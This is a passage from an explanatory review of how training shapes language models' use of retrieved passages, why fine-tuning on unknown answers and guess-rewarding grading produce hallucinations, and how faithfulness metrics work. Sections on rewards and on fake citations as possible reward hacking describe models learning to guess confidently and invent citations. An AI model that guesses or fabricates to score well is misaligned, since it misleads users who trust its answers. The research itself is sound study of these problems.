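| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 8.5% |

Longpre and colleagues had trained on one retrieved passage per question, which often lacked the answer. With 100 passages, the model could almost always find the answer in its input. The ratio depends mainly on the number of passages in training. A reader trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions. Both studies found that better retrieval in training makes a model rely on its passages, so they agree more than their headline results suggest.

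Retrieval quality doesn't fully explain memorization, however. With a single passage, TriviaQA had the better retrieval of the two datasets but more than twice the memorization, possibly because trivia questions ask about facts the model is more likely to have stored. Chen and colleagues expected their result not to hold for models with much richer knowledge or datasets with much worse retrieval, and they tested only short answers. ELI5 has long answers and poor retrieval, so the random-passage result doesn't conflict with theirs.

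Memory still had an effect when the passages disagreed with one another. When the researchers replaced the answer with a substitute in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the model chose the original answer over the substitute by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and by 59% to 15% on TriviaQA. A model without a preference would have split about evenly. Some of the preference may be because randomly chosen substitutes often look implausible, and it weakened when Chen and colleagues used more realistic ones.

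A model can also take an answer from a passage that doesn't support it. On Natural Questions, the reader copied 96.6% of its answers from its passages. When none of the 100 passages contained the reference answer, it still copied something from them 82.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues then edited the sentences around the answers. For the question of when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "won" to "did not win" in a statement about the 1995 team. When the edits covered every sentence containing the answer, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time after a negation, 84% after a change to "might", and 87% after a change to the future tense. This model would have scored very well on a test that only swaps names, even though these answers weren't faithful to the passages.

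### Reliance that rises and then falls

The models in these studies learned a single task. Chat assistants go through *instruction tuning*, which is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of request paired with example responses. Some requests come with a document and others don't, and training on one kind can make a model worse at the other. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports a test of Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on conversations that users had shared online. Further training on tasks that depend on a supplied text made the model more faithful, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Although the answers also became shorter, which lowers such scores, scores still fell by 22% among answers of similar length.

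*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ordinary instruction tuning makes a model rely more on the documents it is given. The study used three models of about 7 billion parameters and three public instruction datasets, and tested the models repeatedly during training. The tests used invented world events, altered biographies of 500 real people, and requests that go against a famous phrase, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The study measured how often the model's output contained the answer given in the prompt.

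Reliance on the prompt rose and then fell. For Llama 2, it rose from about 30% to 60% and then dropped to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks continued to improve. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to decline. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Telling the model to prioritize the prompt didn't prevent it either.

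Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the model's falling reliance on the passages, using Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets. To check whether the model was learning new facts that contradicted the test passages, they removed all the training examples that mentioned countries or capitals and tested it on altered capital cities, but reliance still fell. To check whether too few examples came with a document, they kept only those that did, about 30% of the dataset, and reliance fell again. It fell even when they trained on SQuAD, in which the paragraph always contains the answer.

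Removing examples whose answers the model could already predict did help. The researchers measured the loss on each reference answer without the document and discarded the quarter of the examples with the lowest loss. Reliance on the document then barely dropped on Alpaca and didn't drop on SQuAD. This is the best evidence in the paper. The smaller training set can't explain the result, because keeping only the examples with documents had shrunk Alpaca far more, and reliance had still declined.

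Their explanation depends on a difference between two kinds of example. If a document says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model can't tell which instrument she played without using the document. If the document says that Einstein loved playing the violin, the model can answer from memory. Suppose the model initially gives "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy and 0.70 for Einstein. The upward push on the correct token's score is one minus its probability, so it is 0.95 for Emmy's example and 0.30 for Einstein's. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to use the document.

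Later the model might give "violin" a probability of 0.99 for Emmy and 0.95 for Einstein. The pushes are now 0.01 and 0.05, so Einstein's example has more influence. If the model's memory of Einstein predicts "violin" more strongly than the document does, the model can reduce the remaining loss by giving more weight to the name "Einstein" and less to the document. It then does the same on questions where the document and its memory disagree.

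Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer over two training steps that change only the attention weights. (Attention determines how much each token draws on the others.) They observed the same rise and fall in attention to the document in Llama 2, but make no causal claim from this. Two other effects could add to the decline. Training also stores the answers to examples like Emmy's in the weights, so the model can eventually answer those from memory too. Teacher forcing can also make a document redundant partway through an answer. If the task is to list the top scorers from a country named in the document, the first player's name in the reference answer already reveals the country.

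### The effect of chat formatting

Instruction tuning also trains a model on text formatted with a *chat template*, a set of markers showing which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* links these markers to poorer use of documents. The researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text and checked whether models could reproduce it. They tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

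Most models made more errors after instruction tuning. When the researchers removed the chat template from the prompt, the same tuned models made fewer errors, and some did better than their pretrained versions. Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters missed 7.9% of the key words with the template and 4.2% without it. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but the template made them less likely to use it.

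*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* also measured attention, using a part of each model that attends strongly to the user's text. With the template, attention to that text fell and attention to the assistant's text rose. To test whether this mattered, the researchers artificially raised attention to the user's text in two Llama 2 models. The larger model's errors fell from 7.9% to 6.3%, but both models did slightly worse on DROP, a test that requires arithmetic on facts from a passage. Attention is therefore probably part of the explanation, but the paper does not treat it as the whole explanation.

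These differences are small. The hidden sentence also doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so the test measures whether a model finds information, not whether it relies on a document over its memory. Even so, the proposed cause is close to that of Goyal and colleagues, who say that models learn to discount the user's text by training on examples they can answer without it. The researchers who ran the hidden-sentence test found that examples that depend on the supplied text were scarce in common open instruction datasets. After they marked those examples with a special token in training, models used documents better when the prompt contained the token.

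### When training makes models depend on passages

More recent experiments found that training can also have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, the 2026 paper whose artificial tasks were described earlier, also fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight came from the question's own subject and the rest from the other subjects, so only the documents' relevance changed.

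At test time, the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or were missing. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the documents supported the right answer, but they did worse with no documents and more often chose the wrong answer when the documents supported it. This pattern, which the paper calls "context addiction", held across model sizes and subjects.

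The comparison model was trained on eight documents about other subjects, which may have taught it to disregard documents and so exaggerated the difference between the runs. Its advantage without documents could also have come from a more familiar input format. But the drop without documents persisted when the researchers tested in the comparison model's own training format, so format alone can't explain it.

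Further tests traced the change to particular parts of the network. Besides attention, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which are associated with stored facts. Training with relevant documents shifted updates away from the feed-forward layers and towards attention. The researchers then trained models on relevant documents while updating only one of these parts. Models with only attention updated did better with helpful documents, while those with only the feed-forward layers updated did better without documents and were less easily misled by bad ones. Because this experiment changed the training itself, it is stronger evidence than measuring attention in finished models.

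A short proof in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* shows why a model can come to store less. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model to reach a given average loss with k tokens of context. If m is larger than k, then

I(m) ≤ I(k)

because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and do whatever the other model did. The proof shows only that a longer context makes it possible to store less, and training need not take that route. The paper's pretraining experiments suggest that it sometimes does. The researchers pretrained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same quantity of text from books, cut into pieces of between 512 and 32,768 tokens. Scores on closed-book questions peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then declined.

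These findings are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, because the training passages differed in how much they helped the models predict the answers. When a model already knows the answers, using the passages lowers its loss very little, and training on many such examples makes it rely on its memory again. The model probably knows fewer of the answers to hard questions on specialist subjects, so relevant documents still lower its loss and it keeps using them. This is the mutual-information argument applied to what a particular model knows. The filtering experiment on SQuAD supports this explanation, since removing the most predictable answers was enough to stop the decline.

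The studies also compare different things. Goyal and colleagues followed models through training and found that their reliance on documents ended well below its peak, though for Llama 2 it was still slightly higher than at the start. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* compares finished models trained with more relevant documents to those trained with less relevant ones. A model could lose some of its reliance late in training and still depend on documents more than a model that was never trained with useful ones.

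### Following a passage that is wrong

The studies also define a good result differently. Suppose an altered passage gives Lyon as the capital of France. Goyal and colleagues count "Lyon" as a success because it is faithful to the passage, and they are testing whether the model follows its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* marks answers against the truth, so a model that follows misleading documents scores lower. By that standard the correct answer is "Paris", even though the passage doesn't support it. Training that makes a model rely more on its passages will therefore raise the first score and lower the second, even if the model's reading comprehension doesn't change.

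Whether a model should follow the passage or its memory depends on the source. An up-to-date document should override the model's memory, but if the passage comes from an unreliable web page, relying on memory may serve the user better. Longpre and colleagues found some resistance to the passage when they replaced the answers in passages with absurd ones. On questions from the training set, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name or place replaced a number or date. They suggest that this resistance could partly protect against planted misinformation. But it was low on questions with unfamiliar answers, so it seems to come more from memorized answers than from a general ability to recognize nonsense.

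A model could also point out the conflict or decline to choose. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to detect when the passages contained conflicting answers, so that the system could abstain. It was 98.6% accurate on conflicts made by the same kind of editing as in its training data, but only 28.6% accurate on conflicts between an older and a newer version of Wikipedia, and 13.6% on conflicts that came from ambiguous questions.

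## Training on answers the model does not know

A closed-book model can answer only from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Likelihood training raises the probability of the reference answer even when that knowledge does not include it.

A model might be trained on the question "Where is Benedict located?", with "Hubbard County" as the reference answer. If it has stored nothing about Benedict and gives that answer a probability of one in 10,000, its loss is 9.2 nats. Memorizing the fact would remove the loss on this one question. But the model can also learn that questions like this are answered with the name of a county. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 county names, the loss falls to 6.9 nats, and it falls on similar questions too. "I don't know" is never the reference answer, so any probability the model gives it raises the loss. The model therefore learns to name a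 county even when it hasn't stored the right one.

### A guess that ignores the question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result of this process a "blind guess". It is the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar training examples:

P(blind) = argmin over P of Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

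Here L is the loss and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, such as its reference answer. P must be the same for every question, whatever it asks. Under the likelihood loss, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model's predictions would move towards this distribution as questions became less familiar.

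They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, first using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model assigned low probability to the right option. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The other had the same familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. If the answer is unknown, the best prediction is 25% for each letter in the first set, with a loss of 1.39 nats, and 50% each for B and C in the second, with a loss of 0.69 nats.

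Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's moved to B and C, whatever the right answer was.

Kang and colleagues compared three sets of training labels on TriviaQA. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, increasingly answered "I don't know" instead. A third was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but these were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on easy and hard questions. Labels that teach a model when to abstain therefore have to depend on what that particular model knows.

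### When answering pays

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more probable. The blind guess is then whatever behaviour earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and compared two rewards for abstaining, −3 and 0. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average

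2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

An answer with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 points on average. If abstaining loses 3 points, as a wrong answer does, the model scores higher on average by answering whenever p is above zero. If abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only when p is above 60%. A random choice among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

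As this arithmetic predicts, models trained with the first reward increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained. The two runs differed only in the reward for abstaining, so the result is good evidence that rewards can determine whether a model guesses. Models trained to predict rewards also defaulted to a blind guess, which matters when developers use their predictions to train other models.

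### Damage to answers the model did know

Training on unknown answers can also make a model worse at questions it could answer before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on closed-book questions about people, places and organizations. They first put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples, and they sorted the questions by the results:

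| Category | Pretrained model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

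They then varied the share of unknown examples while keeping the training set the same size. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all the answers in the training set, but its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen.

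Long training alone did little harm to accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the examples with answers the model did not know, accuracy barely changed between its peak and the fiftieth pass through the training data. At the peak, the model had yet to learn most of these examples, and removing them made almost no difference to accuracy.

A simple regression summarizes the pattern:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

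K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than the model gains from learning the same number of known ones. The formula fits well (R² = 0.86) but not exactly. It predicts 28.6% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only unknown examples, and the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

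That model had scored 37.5% at its peak. Its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while on unknown ones it rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%. None of the test questions were in the training set, so most of the decline came from facts that the model could recall before. Accuracy also fell, though less, on questions about kinds of fact absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, because sorting the questions took more than 15 million model runs.

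Blind guessing doesn't explain why a model would lose answers it knew. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, using invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught some of these facts to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters through further pretraining and held back the rest. When they fine-tuned the model on one type of fact, such as majors, using only people it had never seen, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half.

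The mix of known and unknown facts within each type mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known majors with unknown ones, accuracy fell gradually at first, then sharply once the unknown ones dominated. When they removed the remaining known majors, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. A dataset could contain little new information overall and still harm a model badly on one kind of question.

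The damaged models also attended less to the person's name as they began to write the fact. This resembles the blind guess, because a model that doesn't use the name can respond only to the kind of question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored attention to the name and repaired much of the damage. But those examples could have helped in other ways, so the repair doesn't prove that weaker attention caused the errors.

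### Why accurate training text still leads to errors

Pretraining uses the same likelihood loss and can lead a model to generate false statements even if every training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing generating text with judging whether a statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The judging task mixes valid statements from the training distribution, half of the total, with false ones drawn evenly from E. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The model's rate of false statements when writing then satisfies

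error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because the two tasks weight the same mistake differently. A false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the misjudgment rate and at least twice that to the error rate. Valid statements below the threshold are also misjudged. The model must place as much probability below the threshold as these statements have in the training distribution. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid statements, so the rest must go to false ones.

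The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to everything above the threshold and the share of training text above it. It measures *calibration*, meaning how well a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Likelihood training tends to keep δ small, because if the total probability were too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

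Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model judges every date invalid. It misjudges only the correct date, which makes up half the test, so its misjudgment rate is 0.5. The valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

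For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound relies on a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts seen once to estimate how much of the distribution is missing entirely from the training text. The facts the model gets wrong therefore needn't be the ones it saw once.

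The exact bound subtracts three terms from the singleton rate. Two are small for a calibrated model with many possible wrong answers. The third is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, it is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, that minimum rises to about 18%. Under weaker assumptions, *Innovation* (2026) reached the same qualitative conclusions as an earlier version of this theory, including in cases where the earlier bounds guarantee nothing.

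Invented citations fit this account less well, as the same researchers acknowledged in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Publications are usually listed in several places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so few of them should be singletons, but models often make them up. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such details.

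The bound also applies when the training text contains many examples of "I don't know". A person who writes "I don't know" online is reporting a gap in their own knowledge, which may have little to do with gaps in the model's. Such text is closer to the third set of TriviaQA labels in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where "I don't know" didn't depend on what the model knew, than to the "I don't know" labels that worked.

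### Grading that rewards guessing

The bound doesn't mean that a finished assistant must make things up. Later training can sacrifice calibration, and a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Under this grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining unless p is zero. Kang and colleagues' first reward created the same incentive, because abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer.

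The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 to 75%. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 for the latter, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

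In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four models released in 2025. The percentages below follow from their published scores, and the remaining responses were abstentions:

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
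|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every score. Without the safeguard, the models still answered too often even when given the rule. All four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

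### How well the incentive argument holds up

A language model can generate "I don't know" as an answer, and the models that Kang and colleagues trained did so mainly in response to unfamiliar questions. This counts against *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which rejects the argument on the grounds that a language model must always generate something and has no mechanism for withholding an answer.

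Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Their proof takes a list of all possible models and constructs a set of true answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. They count every mismatch as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The theorem shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it does not rule out a model that abstains when it can't.

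A more useful criticism is that the incentive to guess is not always strong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess always has a fair chance in a multiple-choice test, but in an open-ended one guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a random birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, so the incentive is much stronger when the model has a plausible candidate.

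Benchmarks can affect a model only through the choices developers make. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards and measure the results on the same questions. Kang and colleagues' comparison is a small experiment of this kind. It shows that a reward can produce guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from their rewards.

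Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in three open models, following them from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to preference training and a final stage, usually reinforcement learning. On questions about obscure but real publications and court cases, the estimated share of responses with an invented or misused citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% after the final stage. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards.

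The timing suggests the later rewards weren't the main cause. Fine-tuning on answers the models didn't know could have contributed, though the study didn't test this. Some of the rise must also come from the models learning to follow users' requests, since the pretrained models seldom cited anything. The share of OLMo 2's responses with a citation rose from 5.3% to 54.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

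Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, the rise was not steepest for obscure works, where a real citation exists but is hard to recall. The study's conclusion on whether fake citations are a response to rewards is "possibly, but not proven".

### What the remedies cost

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy. When half the training examples were unknown, Gekhman and colleagues' model scored 43.0% at its peak and 38.8% after 50 passes. But a model trained on many tasks may peak at different times on different tasks, so that no single stopping point suits them all. Dang and colleagues also found substantial damage after only three passes when all the examples of one type were unknown.

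Filtering out the unknown examples makes long training much safer, but the developer has to test every example against the model and repeat the work for a new model that knows different things. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, this testing took 170 answers per question. Filtering too strictly can also lower a model's score. A model trained only on highly known examples scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on "maybe known" examples, which seem to teach a model to use facts it recalls less reliably.

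Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" keeps those questions in the training set and teaches the model to abstain. With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Multiplying these figures gives its score over all the questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
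| Original answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Unknown answers relabelled, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Unknown answers relabelled, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling prevented 34.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 6.7 right ones. The relabelled model therefore scores worse on a test that counts only right answers, but better on one where the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one (6.7/34.6). Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but more than a fifth of the relabelled model's responses were still wrong.

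Relabelling also sets the trade-off in advance, through the rule that decides which examples count as unknown. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers using reinforcement learning can adjust it by changing the reward for abstaining. Long answers are harder to relabel, because a model may know all but a date or two of a person's biography. The new reference answer has to leave out only the unfamiliar details, and Kang and colleagues note that such answers can be expensive to collect.

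In open-book training, filtering out answers the model does not know can do harm, because it also removes the examples where training most rewards the model for reading the passage. Developers therefore need to check whether the passage supports each answer before discarding it as unknown.

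## How faithfulness is measured

A training set can hold hundreds of thousands of answers, far too many for people to check against their passages. Developers therefore rely on automatic metrics, which range from counting shared words to asking a language model for a verdict. These can score the same answer very differently, as an invented example shows. Someone asks when a museum is open and what it costs, and the system retrieves this passage:

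> The museum opened in 1931. It is open every day except Monday. Adults pay 8 euros, and children under 12 enter free.

The model writes a three-sentence answer:

> The museum is open every day except Monday. A ten-year-old can visit without paying. The museum opened in 1931 and adults enter free.

The passage supports all of this except the claim that adults enter free.

### Counting shared words

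The simplest metrics, such as ROUGE-L, count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "Tuesday to Sunday, 8 euros", the museum answer shares no words with it and scores zero, although its first sentence is right. These metrics never compare the answer with the passage, so they can't show whether the passage supports it.

K-Precision does make that comparison, by measuring the share of the answer's words that appear in the passage. *GENIE* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) used it because it had agreed with human judgments better than other word-overlap metrics in earlier tests. In the museum answer, 17 of the 23 words appear in the passage, so the answer scores 74%. The first and third sentences score 100% and the second scores zero, even though the second is a faithful paraphrase and the third makes a false claim using only words from the passage.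 Correcting the error by changing "adults enter free" to "adults have to pay" lowers the answer's score to 67%.

### Testing whether the answer follows

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To test faithfulness, researchers use the passage as the first text and the answer as the second, and they usually count the answer as supported only if the model predicts that it follows. Li and colleagues illustrate the two ways of failing with a text about the approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the regulator rejected the vaccine contradicts the text, and they call this an intrinsic error. A summary that says China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine makes an extrinsic error, because the text doesn't mention China. The first error would barely lower a word-overlap score, because it changes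 only one word.

The result also depends on how much text the entailment model checks at once. A perfect model would fail the museum answer as a whole, because one claim in it is false, but would pass two of its three sentences if it checked each one separately.

Entailment models make mistakes. Yehudai and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters, along with checks of format and general quality, to filter question-answer pairs that a language model had written. People judged 53% of a sample of answers faithful before filtering and 76% afterwards. The other checks may have contributed to the improvement, but the 24% still judged unfaithful had all passed the entailment check. The annotators said the remaining errors were often subtle. Some were true details that the passage didn't contain.

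Many entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences, but evidence often runs to several paragraphs, so researchers have trained checkers for longer evidence. AlignScore, released in 2023, splits the evidence into chunks, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. It can miss support that is spread over two chunks, as could happen in the George Harrison example if his date of birth and the album's release date were in different chunks. MiniCheck, released in 2024, uses GPT-4 to write training examples that require a checker to combine facts from several sentences. The resulting models are small, so they can check many claims with little compute.

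### Asking questions and splitting claims

Question-based metrics check an answer by generating questions from it. For each important phrase in the answer, one model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer, and another model answers the question from the passage. The metric then compares the second model's response with the original phrase. Suppose that, according to the passage, children under 12 enter free. For the incorrect sentence "adults enter free", the question might be "Who enters free?" The response is "children under 12", which doesn't match "adults", so the metric detects the error. For the correct sentence "a ten-year-old can visit without paying", the question "Who can visit without paying?" also produces "children under 12". A metric that compares only the words will wrongly reject this sentence because "children under 12" doesn't match "a ten-year-old".

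FActScore, a metric from 2023 for long answers, has a language model split the text into short claims that each state one fact. It then checks each claim against a source and calculates

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

Three of the four claims in the museum answer are supported, so its claim precision is 75%. Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. Wallat and colleagues point out that a short statement often depends on the rest of the answer for its meaning, which makes it hard to extract as a complete claim.

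Assuming the checkers make no mistakes and the quiz has one question per claim, the museum answer gets these scores:

| Metric | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words found in the passage | 100% | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| Entailment, by sentence | Pass | Pass | Fail | 67% |
| Entailment, all at once | | | | Fail |
| Questions, matching words only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
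| Supported claims | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 75% |

Word overlap and claim precision give almost the same total, but they score the second sentence and the false half of the third differently. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two metrics detect the same errors.

### Scoring citations

When a model cites passages, a metric can check each sentence against only the passages that sentence cites. ALCE, a benchmark from 2023, does this with an entailment model. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their sentence. ALCE counts a citation against precision if the cited passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other cited passages support it without that passage.

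If every sentence of the museum answer cites the passage, both recall and precision are two-thirds. Deleting the citation from the third sentence raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at two-thirds, even though the answer still contains the false claim. A high precision score alone can therefore mean that the model left its doubtful sentences uncited.

Wallat and colleagues give an example of a response that has no citation for the fact the user requested. The user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The response attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months". Averaging over the five citations would not show whether three months is right.

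### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives the passage, the answer and written grading instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), a test of answers based on a supplied document, uses judges in two steps. They first disqualify responses that don't properly address the user's request, then check whether the document fully supports each remaining response, so one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. In the original version, the final score averaged the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o over 1,719 examples. Using models from three companies limits the effect of any judge's bias towards its own company's style.

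Google DeepMind (2025) later added tests of recall from memory, web search and questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these scores for the eight models with the highest averages across all four tests in December 2025:

| Model | Grounding in a document | Recall from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
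| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Developers have released stronger models since then, so the table doesn't show which model leads in late 2026. It does show that a model can improve at one task without improving at the other. Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored five points lower on grounding, where each score has a margin of error of only about two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding despite recalling less than a third of the facts. Responses that the judges disqualified as unhelpful also lower the grounding score, so o3's 36.2% doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of its answers contained unsupported claims.

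Since 2023, the company Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate. It replaced its original test set with a larger, harder one to keep up with newer models. Its first leaderboard used a trained checker. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) adds FaithJudge, a language-model judge that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations. Because both the questions and the judges change, scores from different versions of a leaderboard aren't directly comparable.

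### How often metrics agree with people

Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators on whether sources supported claims. The judges agreed with the first annotator on 80–90% of one set of claims and with the second on 90–95% of another. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

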